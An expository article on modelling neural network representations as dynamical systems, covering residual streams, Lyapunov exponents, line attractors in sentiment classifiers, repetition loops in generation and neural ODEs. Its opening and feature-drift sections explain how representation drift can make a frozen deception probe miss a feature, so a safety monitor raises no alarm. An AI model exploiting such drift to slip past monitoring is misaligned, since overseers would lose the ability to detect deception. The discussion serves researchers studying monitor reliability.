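# Modelling Neural Network Representations as Dynamical Systems Across Depth

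## Layers as time steps: the basic idea

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum or an insect population counted every summer. A neural network also fits this description. It transforms its input through a series of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers that represents the input at that point. If we treat this list as the system's state and the layer number as the time, a sentence passing through the network traces a path. We can then study that path with concepts that physicists and engineers apply to pendulums, such as stability and rates of divergence.

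Researchers have treated layers as time steps since about 2017, at first mostly out of mathematical interest. Large language models have made the work more practical, because safety researchers want to monitor a model's internal representations for signs of deception, for example. Such a monitor works only while the representations keep the form they had when it was built. A model of how representations move through the layers might help detect when that form changes, but it is unclear how well, since it can describe the motion accurately on average and still miss a change in the few directions the monitor depends on. Much of the evidence comes from recent preprints on open models far smaller than commercial ones.

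### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers learned in training), applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. Each list is called an activation vector, and we can treat its entries as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, where distances and directions make sense. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

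GPT-2 is a transformer, like most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts each token off as a vector. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, so that one layer amounts to

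h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector before layer l and f_l stands for everything that the layer computes. (The simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation has the same form, which is how the mathematicians came in.) The running vector h is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the recursion out in full: the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far.

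The additive form suits the dynamical reading because the difference between two consecutive vectors is exactly what the layer between them added. The speed and direction of the motion therefore describe that layer's contribution. But when a layer adds little, the next vector is close to the current one, so a forecast of no change will look accurate. A fitted model's accuracy is meaningful only if it beats this forecast, which is called the identity baseline.

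The state is the vector whose change across layers a researcher models, and the sequence of states that one input passes through is its trajectory. The state is usually the residual stream at one token, but attention makes that token's next state depend on the states of other tokens too. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a preprint about models of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 type, therefore describes depth as a controlled system, meaning one with inputs from outside, and treats the other tokens as those inputs. Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a preprint that combines a review with small experiments, instead takes the vectors of all tokens together as the state. This removes the outside inputs, but the state then has as many vectors as the prompt has tokens.

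### A network with one number

Most of the vocabulary needs no more than a toy. Suppose that the state is a single number and that every layer applies the rule

h(l+1) = h(l) + 0.5(2 − h(l))

Each layer halves the gap between the state and 2. From h = 0, the trajectory moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and continues toward 2. A state that starts at exactly 2 stays there because the update is zero, so 2 is a fixed point, meaning a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is also an attractor, which is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories move toward. Not every fixed point is an attractor. If the rule had a minus sign instead of a plus, 2 would still be a fixed point, but a trajectory that starts at 1.9 would move to 1.85, then 1.775, and continue away from 2.

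If we disturb the original system by starting it at 0.4 instead of 0, the trajectory becomes 1.2, 1.6, 1.8. The gap between the two trajectories shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05, so three layers remove seven eighths of the disturbance.

The factor of 0.5 by which each layer multiplies a small difference is the Jacobian of this system. When the state has many entries, the Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input entry on each output entry. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves. A fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are smaller than one in absolute value, as 0.5 is here. The product of several layers' Jacobians gives their combined effect on a small difference.

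The finite-time Lyapunov exponent condenses that product into one number, the average rate at which a small difference grows over a limited number of steps. Over K layers it is

λ = (1/K) ln(difference after K layers / difference at the start)

which in the toy comes to (1/3) ln(0.05/0.4), or about −0.69. Negative values mean that neighbouring trajectories draw together and positive values that they separate. When the state has many entries, differences in some directions grow faster than in others, and the exponent usually quoted belongs to the direction that grows fastest. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this quantity as the number of steps goes to infinity. No network has infinitely many layers, and *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adopts the finite-time version because it captures transient behaviour.

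When the state has two or more entries, high exponents for single layers do not imply a high exponent for the whole stack. For example, one layer might double differences in the first entry and halve them in the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer alone stretches some differences by a factor of two, but together they leave every difference at its original size.

Small classifiers show most clearly what such an exponent can reveal about a real network. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, trained plain multilayer networks to sort points in a plane into two classes and computed the exponent for each input point. In narrow, deep networks, the large exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the input changes the predicted class. In a network that classified images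 of handwritten digits, with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each, inputs with larger exponents also had higher error rates. But the ridges faded as the researchers widened the layers, and they concluded that wide networks separate the classes by a different mechanism. The same picture may therefore not hold for language models, whose layers are very wide.

### Three things that can serve as time

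The toy applied the same rule at every layer, which makes it an autonomous system. An ordinary transformer does not, since each layer has its own weights, and that is what the subscript in f_l records. It is a non-autonomous system. Depth is also only one of the things that can play the part of time in a language model. Farid distinguishes three "clocks":

| Time | State | Rule of change | Number of steps |
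|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | activation vectors | different weights at every layer | about 6 to 100 |
| Generated tokens | the text so far | the same network each time, plus chance in picking the token | as many as the user allows |
| Training steps | the weights | varies with the batch of data and the learning rate | 143,000 for the Pythia models |

Layer-by-layer computation, token generation and training run on nested time scales. Producing one token takes a complete pass through the layers, and training changes the weights used in both of these faster processes.

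Concepts about long-run behaviour, such as attractors, apply best when each generated token counts as a time step, because the weights stay fixed and the process can continue for a long time. When Farid had GPT-2 always pick the most probable next token, 37 of 40 prompts ended in a loop that repeated the same stretch of text. It is fair to call such a loop an attractor, although only the recent part of the state recurs, because the text keeps growing.

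The word fits ordinary layers even less well. Suppose the toy keeps its factor of 0.5 but its three layers pull toward 2, then 5, then −1. Starting from 0, the trajectory is 1, 3, 1, and starting from 0.4, it is 1.2, 3.1, 1.05. The disturbance shrinks to 0.05 as before, but the state keeps changing from one layer to the next. Trajectories that converge across depth are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a fixed point. The network also stops after its last layer, so nobody can check where the states would have settled.

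Whether the weights vary with depth matters for mathematical results about transformers. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in an idealised transformer, with attention alone and the same weights at every depth, the tokens' vectors gather into clusters. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) notes that such results usually assume the autonomous case, in which the weights are fixed, and cites numerical evidence that weights which vary with depth may prevent the clustering. Farid's measurement on GPT-2 suggests the same. He averaged the directions of all the token vectors and took the length of the average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so training had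 removed the behaviour that the theorem describes, at least in this one small model.

Some authors use "attractor" in a narrower sense. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) describes work by Jacobs and colleagues on a large image-processing transformer, whose states converged in direction toward what they call "angular attractors". This finding applies to the direction of the vectors across the network's existing layers, not to what would happen if the network had more layers.

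### Features, probes and drift

A state of several hundred numbers is hard to interpret until researchers find features in it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. They measure how strongly a state expresses the feature by projecting the state onto that direction. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to have a causal effect on behaviour. They treat one direction per feature as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and they warn that a direction that steers a model toward refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

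Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two common tools for finding features. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to recognise a property from activations; a frozen probe is not retrained afterwards. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An SAE does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, typically several times as many as the state has dimensions, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. The dictionary is large because of the hypothesis that networks represent more features than the space has dimensions, with some overlap between them. Many of the learned directions look meaningful, but Barez and colleagues caution that some may play no causal role, and they list instability between training runs among the method's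 failings.

Feature drift is a change in a feature's direction, or in what activates it. It comes in three kinds:

- Between layers, the direction that stands for a property at layer 5 may differ from the one that stands for it at layer 20, so a probe trained at one depth can fail at another.
- Between tokens, the direction or its triggers may shift as a text or a conversation goes on, although the weights have not changed at all.
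- Between versions of a model, further training may move the direction, and a frozen probe from the old version then measures the wrong thing in the new one.

Suppose a state expresses a feature with strength 4, and a monitor raises an alarm when its probe reads above 3. If the feature's direction turns by 60 degrees but the probe keeps the original direction, the probe reads 4 × cos 60° = 2. The monitor raises no alarm, even though the feature's strength is still 4.

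Under drift, a direction stops being an accurate measure of what it used to represent. This is different from movement along a fixed direction. For example, Barez and colleagues describe "persona vectors", directions for character traits such as sycophancy, and report that personality changes during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) correlate strongly with movement along the matching vector.

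### Why fit a model at all

Anyone with a network's weights can run it exactly, so fitting a second, simpler model to its motion needs a justification. One is that the simpler model could predict the effect of a change without another run. In the toy example, knowing the factor 0.5 is enough to work out that a push of 0.4 will arrive three layers later as 0.05. Researchers who steer a language model by adding a vector to its residual stream would like to make similar predictions, but in general they can't. Farid lists as an open problem whether a linear operator fitted to residual-stream trajectories can predict the effect of an intervention several layers ahead.

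A fitted model can also serve as a summary. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a linear map to the layer-to-layer transitions for each topic and uses the map's dominant modes, its main patterns of change, to identify the directions in which representations move. This replaces a long table of activations with a short list of directions, but the list may not capture all of the computation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a preprint on detecting mistakes in reasoning, argues that the motion from layer to layer does not fully determine the computation, and it also uses the state's location at selected depths.

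The remaining purpose is to notice when a computation changes, and the exponent of the whole stack can miss changes that show up in the exponents of single layers. Farid followed Lyapunov exponents through the training of two small Pythia models, using their public intermediate versions and eight prompts of 16 tokens. In the smaller model, which has six layers, the exponent of the whole stack had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, less than 3% of the way through training, and afterwards stayed between 1.11 and 1.18. The average exponent of the single layers, after subtracting the growth of the vectors themselves, rose from 0.75 at the start of training to 2.32 at the end and was still rising at the last checkpoint. The layers were stretching differences more and more, but in directions that the next layer did not stretch further, much like the pair of layers that cancel each other out.

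## Dynamics over time steps: a sentiment classifier and a text generator

An ordinary transformer has different weights at every layer, which is why ideas such as fixed points fit its depth so loosely. Recurrent neural networks, the standard networks for text before transformers, do not have this problem, because they apply the same weights at every step. A recurrent network takes in a text one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates by the rule

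h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the vector of the token at position t. F stays the same from the first token to the last. The tokens differ, so the system is autonomous only while the input stays constant, and researchers usually look for its fixed points with the input set to zero. When the text ends, an output layer turns the last state into an answer.

### Fixed-point analysis

Nobody can solve by hand for the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units. David Sussillo and Omri Barak therefore proposed in 2013 to search for them numerically, by minimising

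q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of entries in the state. Apart from the factor 1/N, this is the squared distance that the state moves in one step without input, in other words its squared speed. The search starts from a state that the trained network really passes through and adjusts that state, leaving the weights alone, until q is almost zero. Many searches from different starting states give a map of the places where the state stands still or hardly moves.

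The next step is to linearise the network at each of these places. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement d from it approximately follows

d(t) = J d(t−1) + B x(t)

Here J is the Jacobian with respect to the state and B the Jacobian with respect to the input. The eigenvalues of J determine how long the network remembers a change in its state. When |λ| < 1, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by |λ| at every token and falls to about 37% of its size after τ = 1/|ln|λ|| tokens. This takes 1.4 tokens for λ = 0.5, 9.5 for 0.9, and 1,000 for 0.999.

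An eigenvalue of exactly one means a displacement neither shrinks nor grows. Suppose the state has two entries, a and b. Each word adds something to both, but between words a stays the same while b halves. Without input, every state with b = 0 is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line. If we push the state off the line by changing b, it falls back within a few steps. If we push it along the line by changing a, it stays where we put it. The line is called a line attractor because it attracts the states around it, although no single point on it attracts all its neighbours. The position along the line can store a running total.

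### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found this arrangement in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four architectures. Three of them (LSTM, GRU and the update-gate network) have learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step, and the fourth is a "vanilla" network without gates. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

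Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the trained LSTM's states, while an untrained LSTM's states varied along many more. Within the space of those few directions, each trajectory began near the middle and drifted toward one end for a positive review and toward the other for a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" moved the state, while neutral words hardly changed it.

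That looked like a line attractor, so the researchers tested two predictions. If the network has a line attractor, its state should settle when the words stop. When they started the network from random states and gave it no input, its speed approached zero within a few steps every time. The fixed points should also form a line. About 500 searches that ended with q below 10⁻⁸ gave points along a single curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the output layer's weights, so moving along it made the verdict more positive or more negative.

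The eigenvalues of the linearised system showed that the network could hold a position on that curve for the length of a typical review. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest much less. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, the effect of the first word has decayed to 84% of its original size in the slowest mode and to 17% in the next two.

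What a single word does then comes down to one short expression. Its contribution to the state k tokens later, along the slowest mode, is

λ₁ᵏ × (ℓ₁ · Bx) × r₁

The dot product ℓ₁ · Bx measures how much of the word's immediate effect goes into the slow mode, and r₁ is the direction in which the network retains it. Here ℓ₁ and r₁ are the left and right eigenvectors of J for its largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the dot product for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, which they chose with a simple word-counting classifier. At fixed points all along the line, it was near zero for the neutral words and had opposite signs for the positive and negative words. The vector r₁ pointed along the line. Since λ₁ᵏ stays close to one, a word's position in the review makes little difference, and the network is mostly counting positive and negative words.

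The linearised system is useful for explaining what each word does, but it cannot replace the network. When the researchers used the linearisation at the nearest fixed point to predict one step ahead, the error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. They did not compare this with the identity baseline, which predicts no change and may also do well because the state often moves slowly. Over many steps the errors added up, the predicted trajectory drifted away from the true one, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained on the task from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the failure.

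The test accuracies show how much of the task can be done by counting. The first row gives the accuracy of a "bag-of-words" classifier, which ignores word order.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

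On IMDB the bag of words beat every recurrent network. Yelp was the only dataset on which all the gated networks did better, by about two points, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a further mechanism for phrases such as "not bad". The linearised system cannot represent such a mechanism because it adds up the effects of the words separately, and the effect of "bad" here depends on "not". The line attractor appeared across all four architectures and all three datasets, except in the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

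Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied the missing mechanism in a follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020). They used an artificial task with known right answers, in which "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" acted on the next four. The trained GRU again had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. They also found faster-decaying modes associated with "extremely" and "not", so the slow mode holds the sentiment total while the short-lived modes track the modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that a network sorting texts into N categories has attractors that form an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three.

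### A Koopman analysis of the same task

Fixed-point analysis gives a different linear system at every point. In the preprint *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) instead fitted one matrix for the whole state space. Their method approximates the Koopman operator, a linear operator that describes a nonlinear system through functions of its state. They trained a GRU with 256 units on IMDB, recorded its states on 64 test reviews, and used least squares to find the matrix that best maps each state to the next. The fit uses only the states, not the words.

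Four eigenvalues of this matrix were above 0.99 in absolute value (0.9999, 0.9965 and a complex pair at 0.9942 ± 0.0035i), so the corresponding patterns persist for hundreds of tokens. Naiman and Azencot projected the states onto the eigenvectors and checked which words increased the projections. The first two eigenvectors responded to positive words and the complex pair to negative ones. The eighth eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "quite ok". Naiman and Azencot conclude that the attractor has more dimensions than a line. Their disagreement with the earlier study is smaller than it seems, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also seen a few slow modes and chose to study only the slowest.

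The matrix reproduced more than 99% of the GRU's classifications, but this is a lenient test. Every prediction starts from the network's true previous state, and one more token rarely changes the classification, so the identity baseline would presumably agree almost as often. Naiman and Azencot square the distances before dividing, so their reported relative error of 0.095 corresponds to a typical error of about 31% of the state's length, compared with about 10% for the local linearisations. Some of that error is unavoidable because the matrix doesn't take words as input and so can't account for what the next word will add. For the same reason, it can't be used to calculate the effect of a particular word. The method does provide a quick decomposition without a search for fixed points. The researchers also applied it to a network that reconstructs heartbeat recordings, where pairs of eigenvectors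 corresponded to separate parts of a normal beat.

### Why the recurrent result is so strong

The line attractor is about the best result that fitting a dynamical model to a network can give. The network applies the same update rule at every step to a state of fixed size, so fixed points are well defined and a search can find them. For most purposes, the resulting model consists of just one slow direction and one number per word. It also describes the mechanism by which a word affects the verdict, so it can be used to predict what an intervention should do. A push along the line should last until the end of the review and shift the verdict, while a push of the same size across the line should mostly vanish after a few tokens.

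Maheswaranathan and colleagues intervened in this way when they cut off the input and watched the state settle. They did not report pushing the state along the line directly, so the evidence for that part of the mechanism comes from Jacobians, which describe only the effects of small pushes. Even so, few models fitted to transformers make predictions this definite.

### Repetition loops in generated text

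A transformer that generates text also uses the same weights at every step, but the state it acts on does not have a fixed size. At each step, the network uses the whole context, which is the prompt plus the text generated so far, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks one token with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature, and appends it to the context. When T is near zero, the sampler almost always picks the token with the highest score. Higher values make the choice more random.

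Farid found that repetition loops under such "greedy" decoding were just as common in Pythia-160M as in GPT-2, and a typical loop in both models was a little over 20 tokens long. He then asked how likely a loop is to break when tokens are sampled with some randomness.

This probability can be calculated for any temperature from one greedy run, without sampling, because the context and all the scores are known in advance as long as the sampler keeps picking the loop's own tokens. Suppose that at some position the loop's token has only one likely alternative, whose score is lower by 2. At T = 1 the sampler picks the alternative with probability e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²), or about 12%. At T = 0.5 the exponent doubles and the probability drops to 1.8%. At low temperatures the chance of escape is therefore roughly proportional to exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This is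 the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the gap is an energy barrier that molecules have to cross. Farid points out that the law follows almost directly from the sampling formula, so his measurements, which match it closely, provide little information about the network itself.

The gap grows as a loop repeats. In GPT-2 the median of the smallest gap in a cycle was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. It was larger in the sixth cycle than in the second in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid could compare, and in 35 of 37 in Pythia-160M. Each repetition adds another copy of the same text to the context, which makes a further repetition more probable. In most loops the growth levels off. A curve with a ceiling fit 21 of the 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of the 37 Pythia loops better than a straight line or a logarithm did, with median ceilings of 4.2 and 3.6. At T = 0.5,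 counting only the closest competitor, the chance of escape is about one in three with a gap of 0.36 and about 1 in 4,400 with a gap of 4.2.

Whether the gap has a ceiling affects whether a loop counts as an attractor. If the gap grew steadily without limit, a loop would have a positive chance of lasting forever at any temperature above zero. With a ceiling, the sampler is certain to leave eventually, although this may take far longer than anyone runs the model. Whether a loop traps the sampler therefore depends on the length of the text. In GPT-2, a typical loop had an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 cycles at 0.40. The temperature for an even chance also rose with model size. For 16 cycles, it was 0.43 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.64 in the one with a billion, the largest Farid tested.

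He could describe each loop with three numbers: the starting gap, the ceiling and the speed of approach. From these and one constant per model, he calculated the break-even temperature for 4 to 256 cycles with a median error between 9% and 25%. So there is a small model here too, but it covers only half of the mechanism because it assumes the growth of the gap without tracing it to attention heads or directions inside the network.

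Farid also tested three interventions based on the model, but they worked poorly. Raising the temperature each time a program detected a loop cut the share of GPT-2 texts at T = 0.3 that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive by a looser measure. Going back to the start of a loop and sampling again removed every exact loop at T = 0.5 but left 91% of the texts repetitive. A controller that kept adjusting the temperature produced coherent text in 21% to 83% of cases, while the best fixed temperature, 0.8, achieved 82%. Farid's explanation is that all three methods change the randomness, while the repetition is caused by the repeated text still in the context. That is plausible, but he did not test the obvious alternative of editing the context's stored activations.

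Models trained to reason at length may repeat themselves without looping exactly. Farid gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each. At T = 0.2, none of its texts contained an exact loop, but 13 of the 18 ran out of tokens as the model returned to the same step in slightly different words. It reached an answer for 28% of the problems at this temperature and 61% at T = 0.6. With only 18 problems, the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

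### Small disturbances in a chain of thought

In the preprint *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied the opposite question of what happens to two runs that start almost alike. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, or a "chain of thought", before it answers. They chose greedy decoding so that identical starts would give identical texts. Then they added tiny random vectors to the prompt's token vectors, about as small as rounding in the model's 16-bit arithmetic allowed, and measured how far apart the activations moved as the text grew.

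In about 90% of the pairs, both runs at first produced exactly the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes even shrank. In a textbook chaotic system, that distance would grow exponentially from the start, at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. Here, the disturbance eventually changed the choice between two close candidates, the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped and soon reached its maximum. Exponential curves generally fitted these data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues recommend counting the tokens until the first difference instead.

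The jump seems to come from the sampler, which can only pick one token or another, and not from the layers. The network responds smoothly to a small disturbance. When the researchers followed one through the layers of a single pass, its size in the middle of the network was almost exactly proportional to its size at the start (an exponent of 0.993, where 1 means proportional).

They also limited how many previous tokens attention could reach. The runs never separated with a window of one token, because attention is the only route by which one position can affect a later one. They separated almost at once with very small windows, never with medium ones, and after a longer delay with large ones. The result for medium windows is more informative than the one-token result. The disturbed prompt drops out of the window before it has changed any token, so the window then contains the same text in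 both runs. This supports treating the context as the state. Jaca and colleagues reach the same conclusion from different evidence. They found that distances between the activations at single tokens were noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, so they averaged over windows of 16 tokens.

Calling this "chaos" overstates the evidence. The runs are sensitive to their starting point, but the exponent that would define chaos could not be estimated reliably, and the experiments on generated text used only one model. A formal obstacle to chaos is that a greedy generator whose next token depends only on a limited number of previous tokens has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually repeat itself. Two runs can still separate after one changed token and each later fall into its own loop.

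For coherent text, researchers have measured sensitivity but have found nothing as compact as the line attractor. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, a preprint on GPT-2-medium, Ugail and Howard (2026) tried a single summary score instead. It combines two measures from brain research, one of long-range correlation over time and one of how much the synchrony between activations fluctuates. Over texts of 256 tokens, the score was higher when the prompt asked for structured reasoning than when it asked for a repeated word or when the temperature was very high. Both the prompt and the temperature differed in the comparison with repetition, so it is unclear which of them affected the score. A higher score also does not show which direction to push the state in, or how the push would change the text.

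## Residual networks as differential equations

It may be possible to treat the depth of a residual network as continuous, unlike text generation, which advances in whole tokens. If each layer changes the state only a little, and neighbouring layers change it in similar ways, the state's trajectory across depth looks like a smooth curve, and a differential equation can describe it. Theorems about differential equations would then apply to the network too. Much of the mathematical literature assumes this, but experiments on trained networks give mixed results, and whether the description fits depends largely on the initial weights.

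### From a layer to an Euler step

An ordinary differential equation (ODE), dh/dt = f(h, t), gives the velocity of a state h at every time t. To follow the state on a computer, we can use Euler's method, which pretends that the velocity stays constant for a short time Δ:

h(t + Δ) = h(t) + Δ f(h(t), t)

We then compute the velocity at the new point and take another step. If Δ is 1 and t counts layers, each step is the residual update, h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

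We can write any sequence of updates this way, so this is only notation so far. The claim has content if the steps are small enough for Euler's method to stay close to the true solution. Suppose dh/dt = −h and h starts at 1. The exact solution, e^(−t), is 0.368 at t = 1. Euler's method gives 0 with one step, 0.349 with ten steps that each multiply the state by 0.9, and 0.366 with a hundred steps. The velocity changes during each step, which causes an error proportional to Δ². There are 1/Δ steps, so the total error is roughly proportional to Δ, and ten times as many steps make it about ten times smaller.

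The toy network that halves its distance to 2 at every layer does badly by this standard. Each layer is an Euler step of size 1 for the equation dh/dt = 0.5(2 − h). The equation's true solution still has 22% of the initial distance left after three units of time, while the network has 12.5% left after three layers.

To compare networks of different depths, we let them all run for one unit of time, so that each of L layers takes a step of 1/L:

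h(l+1) = h(l) + (1/L) F(h(l), l/L)

For F to approach a fixed, smooth function as L grows, each layer's update must shrink like 1/L. Neighbouring layers must also compute nearly the same update, which in practice means that their weights vary smoothly with depth.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, made the second requirement precise. They proved that the distance between the network's state and the ODE's solution is at most

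C (e^K − 1) / (2KL)

where K says how strongly F can magnify a difference between two states, and C is the largest acceleration along the way. The L in the denominator looks reassuring, but C includes the rate at which F changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, that rate grows in proportion to L and cancels the benefit of more layers.

One of their examples has a single weight θ per layer that alternates between +1 and −1. Every layer adds θ²/L to the state, so the network ends exactly 1 above its starting point. An ODE that interpolates the weights ends 1/3 above the start, because θ passes through 0 between each pair of layers and the ODE adds nothing at that point. The gap of 2/3 is the same at any depth. Interpolating the updates instead of the weights would close this gap, since all the updates are equal. A finished network does not determine what happens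 between its layers, so anyone who describes it as an ODE has to choose how to interpolate.

### What a neural ODE does instead

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) removed the need for this choice by dropping the layers. Their network takes a state and returns its derivative. A standard numerical solver starts from the input, calls the network as often as needed, and returns the state at the end of the time interval. An adaptive solver takes small steps where the derivative changes quickly and large ones elsewhere, so some inputs need more computation than others. The user can also get a faster answer by accepting a less precise one.

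The design also saves memory. Training normally requires storing the activations of every layer. Sander and colleagues estimate that for a 152-layer image network, these take about 22 GiB per batch of 128 images, a hundred times as much as the weights. An ODE solver can instead recover the earlier states by starting from the final one and running time backward.

This reversibility also restricts what a neural ODE can compute. Two solutions of the same equation never meet, because from the meeting point they would have to share both their future and their past. With a one-number state, a neural ODE therefore cannot swap 1 and −1. A residual layer does it in one step with the update −2h, simply by overshooting. Sander and colleagues trained a residual network with 300 layers whose trajectories cross in just this way, so even great depth does not guarantee ODE-like behaviour. (With more dimensions,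 trajectories can go around each other and the restriction matters less.)

### What trained networks do as depth grows

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, tested the two requirements by training the same kind of network at many depths L and measuring how the weights changed. Each layer in their simpler networks adds δ σ(Ah + b) to its input h, where A and b are weights, σ is the nonlinear function, and δ is a learned multiplier. The neural ODE picture requires δ to shrink like 1/L and A and b to settle into smooth functions of depth. They found three patterns, none of which met both requirements.

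| Network | Greatest depth | What happened to the weights | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, σ = tanh | 10,321 | smooth across layers; δ shrank like L^(−0.7) and A like L^(−0.2) or L^(−0.3) | a linear ODE |
| Fully connected, σ = ReLU | 10,321 | a smooth trend plus large jumps between neighbours | probably a stochastic differential equation |
| Convolutional, on small photographs | 121 | the largest weights hardly shrank, and few layers had large ones | neither |

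The tanh networks came closest, since the exponents of δ and A added up to about 1 and the whole update therefore shrank like 1/L. The sum stayed near 1 when the researchers varied the learning rate, although each exponent changed. But because A itself shrinks, the input to tanh approaches zero, where tanh(z) is almost equal to z. Cohen and colleagues proved that the limit is then dh/dt = Ah + b, without any nonlinearity. With an exponent of 0.25, the weights shrink so slowly that in a network of 10,000 layers they are still a tenth of their size in a network with one layer, so this limit is of little use for describing networks of ordinary depth.

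In the ReLU networks, the running sum of the weights over the layers looked like a random walk. A stochastic differential equation, which is an ODE with continual random noise, can describe this. (The table entry is marked "probably" because the researchers' proof needs a smooth σ, and ReLU is not smooth.) When the researchers removed the jumps between layers and kept only the smooth trend, the training loss rose about tenfold. The network's performance therefore depended on the differences between neighbouring layers, which were not just leftovers from the random starting weights. Doing the same to the tanh networks changed nothing.

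The convolutional networks, which are closest to what people use, fit worst. Their test error was between 6% and 7% at almost every depth from 8 to 121, so the additional layers contributed little. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), which continues this work, again finds that the limit can be an ODE, a stochastic equation or neither.

Initialisation explains part of the disagreement between theory and experiment. Developers usually draw each layer's weights independently, so the weights of neighbouring layers are unrelated when training begins. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that such a network approaches a stochastic differential equation as it gets deeper if its updates are scaled by 1/√L. The factor is 1/√L because independent updates partly cancel, so L of them add up to about √L times the size of one. With a factor of 1/L, their sum would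 shrink to zero as depth increased. The limit is a neural ODE only if the starting weights vary smoothly with depth, in which case the right factor is 1/L.

Training can preserve that smoothness. If two neighbouring layers have similar weights and receive similar states, they also receive similar gradients, so they stay similar. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks with linear layers and an explicit factor of 1/L, assuming that the initial weights are small, that the initial weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by L, and that the initial loss is low. The differences between neighbours then stay within a bound of that form throughout training, and the weights converge to a smooth function.

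*Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear layers. Each layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, applies σ and multiplies the result by a matrix V. Every layer starts with the same random W and with V = 0, so the layers initially leave the state unchanged. For any finite training time, the difference between neighbouring layers then stays below a constant divided by L. The constant grows exponentially with training time, so at a given depth the guarantee weakens as training goes on. For unlimited training, the paper requires layer widths at least proportional to the number of training examples. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps and a bounded, smooth σ, which excludes ReLU.

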